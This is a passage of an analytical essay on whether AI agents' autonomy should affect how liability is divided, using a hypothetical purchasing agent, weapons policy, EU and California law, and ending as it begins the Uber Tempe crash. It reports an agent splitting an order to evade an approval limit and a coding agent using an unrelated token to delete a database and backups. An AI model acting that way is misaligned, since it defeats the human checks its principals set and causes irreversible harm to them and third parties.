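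Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between capability and autonomy, but Bradshaw and colleagues treat both as meanings of "autonomy". They also argue that autonomy depends on the task and the situation. Even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough, so a score for the machine alone is incomplete.

A single score would combine the purchasing agent's self-sufficiency, which depends largely on the developer, with its self-directedness, which depends on the building company. If the developer made the agent more capable and the company responded by lowering the agent's approval limit, the combined score could stay the same even though both had changed their conduct.

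The company had given the agent freedom over small purchases, and the agent used that freedom to make a large one by splitting the solvent order. It was more self-directed than the company intended, and neither its capability nor its official permissions would show this.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using autonomy levels. It objected that people took them to mean a vehicle operates at one level at a time and hands whole tasks to a computer. But a drone might navigate by itself while a person controls its camera, and the division of work can change during a mission.

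The board also thought that levels of autonomy focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the people supervising it. It proposed that designers instead consider which decisions to delegate, to whom, and at what stage of a mission. This advice was about designing and buying equipment, but a court deciding who should have checked the solvent order has to answer much the same questions.

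### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, shows how a regulator can use autonomy without measuring its degree. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 and published the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a person. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can intervene and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

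The boundary therefore depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and decide when to fire. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch can be semi-autonomous if a person chose what it would hit. The operator may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a category as broad as "any tank of this model". A sophisticated missile can thus be classed as less autonomous than a much simpler weapon that picks its own targets.

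*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this definition "functional, not physical". It argues that the Pentagon should apply the same test to software that assigns targets to many drones, because the software may be making the decision to strike.

A weapon that counts as autonomous generally needs three senior officials to review and approve it twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this has to stop or ask an operator for further input.

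The exemptions from senior review depend on more than autonomy. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles is exempt, but the same gun would need a review if the navy wanted to use it to select and shoot people, even though it would be equally autonomous in both cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

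The directive only determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. According to Lawfare, it neither prohibits nor permits any particular type, although people often think it bans some. It is unclear how much difference the directive has made. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, either because no proposal had met the criteria or because officials had waived the review.

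The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care, whatever the weapon's class. The classification does not transfer any of their responsibility to the manufacturer.

### "Appropriate levels" without a scale

The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Despite the word "levels", it provides no scale or minimum. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations discussions, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguous parts of the policy, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic found that it kept significant loopholes.

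The vagueness is useful because defending a ship from a missile arriving in seconds requires different judgment from planning an attack. But it makes the standard hard to apply after an accident, because the parties can disagree about what level of judgment was appropriate.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, so a new text is due if the Pentagon has not already issued one. In July, when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them.

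Congress may also define the standard more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would write the review process into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These requirements would give inspectors a list of features to check for "appropriate judgment", but not a way to measure it by degree.

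If a regulator applied rules like the directive's to purchasing agents, the solvent agent would count as autonomous, because it could choose and place small orders without further human input. The approval step for large orders would not change this, since the directive covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A reviewer would ask whether the agent kept its purchases within the limits the company intended, and asked for help when it couldn't. The agent would fail this review because it split an order to avoid the approval step.

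This would help the cleaner argue that somebody had breached a duty. The rules assigning duties to each party would determine whether the developer should have tested for order-splitting or the company should have set a limit on the total. The classification would not determine how to divide the $300,000 between them.

### Who decides, how complex and what is at stake

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), he and Horowitz separated three ideas: the relationship between the human and the machine, how complex the machine is, and which decision it makes. The relationship depends on whether the machine waits for a person, works under supervision or acts with nobody able to intervene.

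These can vary independently. As they point out, a landmine and a toaster are both simple devices that operate without a human once set, but the landmine is far more dangerous because of what it does.

The same applies to the purchasing agent. If it had split an order for $45,000 of printer paper in the same way, its complexity and its relationship to the employee would have been the same, but the company would have had much less reason to expect an injury. A reasonable company might then have supervised it less. An assessment of negligence has to consider what the agent was buying, and an autonomy score that included this would no longer measure only autonomy.

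Many advocates of new rules on weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that such control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also suggested that it requires the weapon to be designed and tested for effective control, and operators to be properly trained. A person may be able to press a stop button even when none of these conditions is met, a problem that became familiar after Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

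Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a more general form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

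Tracking clearly failed in the solvent case, because the company wanted a person to look at expensive purchases and the agent defeated that purpose while following the wording of the limit. Whether tracing failed is less clear. An engineer at the developer might have known that the agent could split orders, and a manager at the company might have understood how a per-order limit could fail. If both did, both are candidates for responsibility, but the two conditions provide no way to compare their shares. If neither did, there was a lack of control that somebody perhaps had a duty to prevent.

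### Profiles of AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply a similar approach to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They describe an agent by four properties:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. It depends both on how much the agent can change and on whether the environment is simulated, digital or physical.
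- *Goal complexity* is the ability to pursue complicated goals, for example by breaking them into smaller ones.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each property separately and combine the grades into an "agentic profile". AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading players of the board game Go, chose its moves without help but could only play Go. A chatbot has far more generality, though it may only be able to produce text. They expect different profiles to call for different kinds of governance.

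The efficacy grade would matter in the solvent case because it would capture the physical effects of the purchasing agent's actions. The agent worked through suppliers' websites, but its orders brought a physical hazard into a building. A profile that recorded only its digital tools would miss this, so an assessor would have to look at what its purchases could do.

However, researchers disagree about which properties to include. Lassiter and Bent's survey also treats autonomy as one dimension among several, but its list includes "temporal coherence" (consistency in an agent's memory, context and intent) as well as learning and adaptation. Neither dimension has a direct counterpart among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties, and the survey does not include generality, which is one of those four. An expert could therefore influence an agent's profile just by choosing a framework.

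### Adding up a profile

Turning a profile into a single score requires deciding how much each property matters. As an invented example, suppose an expert scores two agents from 0 to 4 on each of four properties.

| Property | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting its own goals | 1 | 4 |
| Choosing the means | 4 | 3 |
| Reach | 3 | 1 |
| Lack of supervision | 4 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 12 | 10 |
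| Total with goal-setting counted twice | 13 | 14 |

Agent A resembles the purchasing agent. It buys what the company asks for, but has a lot of freedom in how it does so. Agent B decides for itself what the company needs, but it can only send requests to other software inside the company, and people often check its work. A is more autonomous if all the properties have equal weight, but B is more autonomous if goal-setting has more than five-thirds of the weight of each other property, as it does when it counts twice.

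Even equal weights involve a judgment that one point of goal-setting is worth one point of reach. The totals also depend on how the expert numbered the scales. If the scores are only ranks, the expert could just as well have numbered the top rank for goal-setting 7 as 4, and B's total would then be 13 against A's 12.

Suppose different developers made the two agents, and B decided to order the solvent and A then bought it. If the developers divided the cleaner's $300,000 in proportion to their agents' totals, A's developer would pay about $164,000 with equal weights and $144,000 with goal-setting counted twice. The difference of about $20,000 is fairly modest, even though the change in weights reverses the ranking.

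Changing the weights would matter much more. If only goal-setting counted, A's developer would pay one-fifth, or $60,000. If only reach counted, it would pay three-quarters, or $225,000. Any other set of weights gives a result between these. The profile alone therefore leaves $165,000 in dispute, even if both experts agree on every score and on how to number the scales.

Supporters of a single index could reply that people often combine unlike things. Exam boards add marks for essays and calculations using weights published before the exam, and economists add the value of haircuts and steel using market prices as weights. A legislature could similarly publish weights for autonomy, which would make the result predictable and prevent experts from choosing weights to suit their clients. But the legislature would need a reason to give goal-setting double weight, and that reason would presumably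 be a view about who ought to pay.

An index would also lose little information if all the properties rose and fell together, because nearly any weights would then rank agents the same way. If one agent scores at least as high as another on every property and higher on at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The CoTrace results and the usage data from Claude Code suggest that real agents will often be harder to compare than this.

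### A proof that responsibility cannot be divided

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) go further in *The Accountability Horizon*, arguing that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements. If their theorem applied to real cases, it would rule out the kind of apportionment that courts carry out.

They begin with a profile of four kinds of autonomy, each running from 0 to 1 or just under it:

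- *Epistemic autonomy* is how independent the agent's beliefs are of its human supervisor's. It is one minus the fraction of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove.
- *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent does something outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve.
- *Evaluative autonomy* is the distance between the agent's objectives and the supervisor's.
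- *Social autonomy* is roughly the share of the agent's communications that it starts by itself.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also define a weighted total of executive, epistemic, evaluative and social autonomy, but the theorem uses only the product of the first two, which they call compound autonomy. In their hospital example, a diagnostic system has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, so its compound autonomy is 0.255. The theorem holds for any weights, which they present as a strength, but this is only because it doesn't use the weighted total. It doesn't use evaluative or social autonomy either.

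The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a feedback loop. For example, an agent might recommend a treatment to a doctor, whose response affects the agent's next recommendation. The theorem also makes three assumptions. First, each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what it would do independently, with executive autonomy setting the proportions. Second, the loop settles into a single stable pattern. Third, a participant has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it has some causal effect on that outcome.

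The requirements for dividing responsibility are:

- *Attributability*: nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they had no causal effect on.
- *Foreseeability*: nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 100%.

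The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect. Attributability then gives everyone outside the loop a share of zero. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member's predictions depend on at least one agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, so no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. Foreseeability then limits each member's share to 1 − Λ. With *n* members, the shares add up to at most

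*n*(1 − Λ).

This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so the shares cannot be complete. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a financial trading system starts just below it, at 0.621. If its compound autonomy rises to 0.70, the three shares add up to at most 90%. Under the same limit, nobody could be responsible for $30,000 of the cleaner's damages.

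### Where the theorem fails for a court

The limit on foresight does not hold for the kind of outcome a court usually considers. If the only outcomes are "injury" and "no injury", anyone outside the loop who can't change the chance of one can't change the chance of the other, so the limit should apply to both. At a compound autonomy of 0.70, each member could then give each outcome a probability of at most 30%, for a total of at most 60%, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

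The error comes from treating a limit on information as a limit on probability. If an agent has caused accidents on 80% of past occasions, people can expect another with considerable confidence, even if its reasoning is completely hidden.

The foreseeability requirement is also far stricter than the law of negligence. Suppose a driver who reads messages at the wheel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone on that journey, and injures a pedestrian. Under this requirement, the driver's share could not exceed 0.01%, or $30 of a $300,000 loss. Under negligence law, a court could hold the driver fully liable, because the risk only has to be foreseeable, not likely.

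That accident involves no AI, yet the foreseeability and completeness requirements still conflict. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result for less autonomous systems by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, but for rare accidents they usually add up to less. In those cases the impossibility comes from the requirements themselves, so it would arise at any level of autonomy.

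The theorem would fit the solvent case badly even without these problems. No person was involved when the ten orders went through, so no feedback loop between a person and the agent produced them. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can be properly divided in systems without such loops, however autonomous the systems are. Even if there had been a loop, the developer and the manager who set the limit would probably have been outside it and received no share of responsibility, although their choices shaped the agent's behavior. The agent could receive a share, which someone else would have to bear.

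Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They accept that this shows only that the model is internally consistent. The test calculated the unassigned share from the same formula as the threshold, so the two were bound to agree.

The theorem therefore gives courts no reason to stop dividing losses. The paper makes a less formal but more useful point, that the way people and agents interact can matter as much as each agent's autonomy. A reviewer whose decisions train the agent is in a different position from one who only checks its finished work, even if the agent's profile is the same. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups when dividing it among individuals fails, and cite joint and several liability as a precedent.

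### Weighing factors without a formula

The aggregation problem matters less to courts than to engineers, because courts often weigh several factors without adding them up. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) lists ten factors for deciding whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, including how much control the employer has over the details of the work, who supplies the tools and how long the job lasts. No formula combines them, yet the classification can determine whether a company pays for an injury the worker causes.

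A profile of an AI agent could work in the same way. For the solvent orders, it might record that the company chose what to buy, the agent chose how to buy it, the agent could order hazardous goods from any supplier, and nobody reviewed the purchases. Each of these facts raises a question about whether someone took enough care. The agent's freedom to split orders raises the question of whether the developer tested it carefully, and the lack of review raises the question of whether the company set its limit carefully. Someone who saw only a total score of 12 out of 16 would not know to ask either question.

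This reply is convincing about evidence but weaker about apportionment, because dividing a loss requires a percentage, whereas deciding whether someone is an employee requires only a yes or no. Two juries could accept the same profile and put the developer's share of a $300,000 loss at 30% and 60%, a difference of $90,000. Juries already disagree like this about human carelessness, so a profile can be useful without removing the disagreement. But a company deciding how much insurance to buy would learn little from the profile.

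Legislators could recover some of that certainty by attaching duties to individual properties, as the Pentagon does with target selection. They might require every agent that can spend money without approval to have a limit on its total spending as well as on each order. Such a rule needs no weights, because an agent's score on one property cannot cancel out its score on another. If the rule made the developer responsible for building the limit and the company responsible for switching it on, the jury in the solvent case could start by asking which of them had failed in its duty.

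## The argument that responsibility should not depend on autonomy

Some lawyers and legislators would leave autonomy out of liability altogether. They want courts to consider who chose to deploy the system, who could have prevented the harm and who profits from the system. They argue that people gave the agent whatever freedom it has, so its freedom is no reason for those people to pay less. Rules that give each party specific duties would let a jury decide the solvent case without rating the agent's autonomy.

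### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from a gap that AI could open in existing law. Many legal rules depend on what the defendant intended or knew. In the US, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If a language model falsely accuses a public figure of crimes, it makes no sense to look for that state of mind in the model, and the people behind it might escape liability.

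Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind. A court can treat an actor as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did, or it can compare the actor's behaviour with that of a reasonable person. They would apply both methods to AI programs, because current programs have no liberty to protect and they argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online-threats case to show that the speaker understood the fear the words would cause, because a looser rule might deter people from lawful speech.

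The liability then falls on people and companies. They can be liable for what an AI program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for hosting a program that a reasonable person would know to be dangerous. Ayres and Balkin add that, in general, replacing a human with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. If a human clerk at the building company had carelessly split the solvent order in the course of the job, the company would have been liable. On this view, buying software to do the clerk's job shouldn't reduce the company's liability.

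The argument is ambiguous about whose conduct a court should judge, which matters for a careful company. A court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable buyer and hold the company responsible for any shortfall, as it would with an employee. Or it could examine only whether the company's managers took reasonable care in choosing and supervising the agent. Ayres and Balkin use both ideas. If the managers had taken reasonable care and the agent still split the order, the first approach could cost the company $300,000 and the second would cost it nothing.

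The AI system's characteristics still matter to them. They think people who use language models for purposes likely to produce defamation should check the output for now, but might reasonably rely on future models that rarely make things up. A user's duty of care would therefore depend on how reliable the system is, which is different from how independently it acts.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

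The economic version of the argument comes largely from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treated the aim of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This suggests holding the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take only the precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

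Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of an accident like the cleaner's. The expected loss is then $3,000 per customer. Either of two precautions would prevent it:

| Precaution | Party | Annual cost per customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a limit on total spending into the agent | Developer | $200 |
| Have an employee check all the small orders | Building company | $2,500 |

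If the developer is liable, it will spend the $200. If the company is liable, it will spend $2,500 to avoid an expected loss of $3,000, which wastes $2.3 million a year across all customers. The companies could avoid this waste by paying the developer to add the limit, if they know about the problem. The cleaner has no contract with either side and can't bargain.

This calculation does not include the agent's autonomy. If the developer already offered a setting that blocks hazardous goods, and a manager could switch it on in ten minutes, the company would become the cheapest avoider even though the agent's autonomy had not changed.

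However, the argument picks one party to bear the loss and does not divide it. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Both precautions in the table pass this test, so a jury could find both parties negligent and give each a share, while the economic argument puts the whole $300,000 on the developer.

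A court would also rarely have figures this good. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed a less demanding test, which holds liable whoever was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. That test helps, but its answer isn't obvious in the solvent case, because the developer knows more about how its agent behaves and the company knows more about what its workers handle.

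Leaving out autonomy removes one source of disagreement, but the remaining criteria can still conflict. The company chose to deploy the agent, but the developer may have been able to prevent the harm more cheaply. Profit doesn't decide between them, because the developer sells the software and the company saves on wages.

### The defence that California has barred

California has adopted part of this approach in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026. The law applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines AI as a system that varies in its level of autonomy, so this rule applies at every level.

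AB 316 explicitly allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". These exceptions were a response to criticism. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, records that two business groups worried judges might exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The committee replied that the bill did not do this, and senators later amended the text to make that clear.

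In the solvent case, the building company could not argue that the agent split the order by itself and that the company therefore owes nothing. But it could argue that:

- a human reviewer would have approved the solvent anyway;
- it had no reason to expect that the agent would split orders; or
- the developer should have found the problem in testing.

The barred argument differs only subtly from the permitted ones. An expert who testifies that nobody could have foreseen the split will have to describe how independently the agent behaved. A judge could presumably allow that description but stop the expert from concluding that it relieves the company of responsibility.

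The statute probably also prevents a jury from assigning the agent a share of the fault. If the agent counted as an "entity", a jury could assign it 70%, and under proportionate liability the cleaner would be $210,000 short because the agent has no money. That would in effect restore the barred defence, so a court is unlikely to read "entity" to include the agent.

The practical effect may be modest. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. It cited an attempt by Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The committee argued for legislating anyway because companies that cannot blame the software have more reason to test and monitor it. The cleaner still has to prove negligence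 or some other ground of liability.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further by making manufacturers strictly liable. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, pre-publication text, 2024).

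A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. None of the articles mentions autonomy, though the provision on learning comes closest. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

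Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or a lack of necessary safety updates, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its agent has this control. If continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, the recitals treat it as newly on the market from that moment, so an agent sold in November 2026 could apparently come under the new rules later.

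One remaining defence is closer to an autonomy argument. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale or while it controlled the product. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The purchasing agent's developer might try it, but human buyers also split orders, so it would be hard to show that nobody could have tested for order splitting.

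The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to;
- the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. This probably wouldn't help the cleaner, since chemical burns are not a typical result of evading a spending limit. Another presumption might help, because if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. According to the recitals, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. Defendants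 can rebut all these presumptions.

Manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain are jointly and severally liable. A third party's conduct does not reduce what these businesses owe, although the injured person's own fault can. If the purchasing agent was defective and caused the burn, its developer would owe the cleaner the full $300,000, even if the building company had set a foolish limit.

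Under the directive, a business that has compensated the victim can claim from others in the supply chain under national law. But the building company is only a customer. It would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control, and choosing an amount in a settings menu probably isn't a substantial modification. The developer's claim against it would therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules on fault and contribution. As in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars, the victim can be paid before the defendants settle their shares, but the directive provides no formula for those shares.

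### AI systems as independent actors

The Munich I Regional Court reached a similar result for AI-written text on May 28, 2026, when it ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that some searches that included the word "scam" produced a summary linking two publishing companies to dubious business practices. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

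*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges distinguished the AI summaries from ordinary search results, which mainly display or link to other people's pages. The court issued a temporary injunction, and Security Management reported that Google would appeal. The ruling supports the view that a company is answerable for what its system produces, however the system produced it. But Google both built and deployed the system, so the court didn't have to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

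Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has rejected the idea that AI agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" them while he was chairman. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him comparing an agent to a hammer and arguing that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. Ferguson also said that when companies claim an agent broke loose, audit trails often show that it did what somebody had told it to do. His remarks are not a rule or a court decision, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) notes that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

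The hammer comparison works badly when an agent breaks its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent had trouble with a login credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, and nobody had told it to delete the data. But the token allowed the deletion, and the cloud platform required no confirmation. Brinsa concludes that permissions matter more than instructions because they determine how much damage an agent can do.

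Ferguson's view that AI is a tool also doesn't determine which person is responsible for the harm. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. On Ferguson's reasoning, the developer of the purchasing agent might escape much of the blame unless it knew, or had reason to know, how the agent would behave. A plaintiff who accepted that the agent is a mere tool would still have to prove that its maker did something wrong.

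Rules that require intent are a further difficulty. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the main statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally. Ayres and Balkin wanted to close this gap. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. The cleaner can avoid the problem by suing for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

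### The responsibility gap

The philosophical objection to this approach is that it makes people answer for things they could not control. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that nobody wrote, and neither its maker nor its operator can foresee everything it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

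Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft decides to bomb soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and they built it to make its own choices. The commander sent it into battle but did not order that attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

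If Matthias and Sparrow are right, people become less responsible for what a system does as it becomes more autonomous. That is the intuition behind apportioning liability by autonomy. AI agents have made this loss of responsibility a more practical concern. In an abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no such identifiable human.

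A business could raise the same objection about money. Suppose the building company had bought an agent with an excellent safety record, limited both single orders and total spending, and audited its purchases every week. Suppose the agent had then opened a second account with a supplier and ordered the solvent through it. Under a strict liability rule for deployers, the company would owe $300,000 for something it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

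One reply is that a business can owe compensation without deserving punishment. Employers already pay for their employees' carelessness even when they have done nothing wrong themselves. Even if nobody deserves blame for the burn, somebody has to bear its cost, and if the businesses don't, the cleaner will. The cleaner had less control over the agent than anyone and earned nothing from it. The EU defends liability without fault on this ground in its recitals, as the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk" in modern production.

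Another reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. The owner of a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody could have known when it would escape. A company that deploys an unpredictable agent also chooses to take a risk, although most purchasing agents are presumably much less dangerous.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow more directly in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for each death it causes. This approach suits accident law well but is less satisfying for war crimes, because a criminal conviction requires a guilty person.

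These replies deal with most of the compensation problem. They don't justify unlimited liability for deployers, because a rule much harsher on AI agents than on human workers could discourage companies from using agents even where they are safer. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with an employee suggests a reasonable limit. The careful company would pay if the agent did something that would have been careless in a human buyer, such as evading a spending limit, but not if it bought a product that any sensible buyer would have thought safe.

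### Dividing the bill between developer and company

The cleaner can therefore be paid without anyone measuring the agent's autonomy. In California, the cleaner could sue both companies and try to prove that the design or the limit was careless, and neither company could avoid liability by blaming the agent. In the EU, if the agent was new enough to come under the revised directive, the cleaner could recover full compensation from the developer by proving that a defect caused the burn. The developer and the building company would then have to settle what share each pays.

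They may have done this in advance by contract. The EU directive prevents a contract from limiting the developer's liability to the cleaner, but it does not give the building company the same protection. Suppose the company had agreed to reimburse the developer for any damages above $12,000, the agent's annual fee. If a court enforced the agreement, the cleaner would still receive $300,000 from the developer, which would recover $288,000 from the company. How the loss was split would depend on the companies' bargaining power rather than the agent's autonomy or who could have prevented the burn.

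If there is no such agreement, the most important fact is probably who controlled the spending limit. If the company had turned off a limit on total spending, a jury might assign it 80% of the fault, or $240,000. If the developer had offered only a limit on single orders and advertised it as a reliable safeguard, the jury might assign the developer 80%, leaving the company to pay $60,000. The agent could place the same ten orders just as independently in both cases, so the $180,000 difference comes from what the company and the developer could each have done about the orders.

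Autonomy is still relevant as evidence of control. The developer may argue that the company could have read the purchase log and cancelled the orders. If the agent placed all ten orders without approval in 40 seconds, the company had no realistic chance to do so. If it placed the same ten without approval at a rate of one a day, somebody could have noticed the pattern by the third or fourth.

The same evidence can also support opposite conclusions about the company's share of responsibility. If an agent can spend $45,000 in 40 seconds, the company has almost no chance to stop it once it starts, which is a reason to reduce the company's share. But if the company knew how fast the agent worked, it had more reason to limit total spending beforehand, which supports a larger share.

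## Whether stated levels show who was in control

If courts are to use autonomy levels to decide who owed which duties, a stated level should match what the human and the machine could actually do when the harm occurred. Crashes and military accidents offer a test, because investigators often knew the official level or mode and had detailed records. In the three best-documented cases, the label matched the human's assigned job fairly well but was a poor guide to whether the human could do that job and to who took the blame.

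### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

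The NTSB describes Uber's system as intended to be level 4, and at level 4 nobody has to watch the road. But the system was still under development, so Uber gave the operator roughly the duties of a level 2 driver. She had to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors and a camera facing the operator recorded what each of them did:

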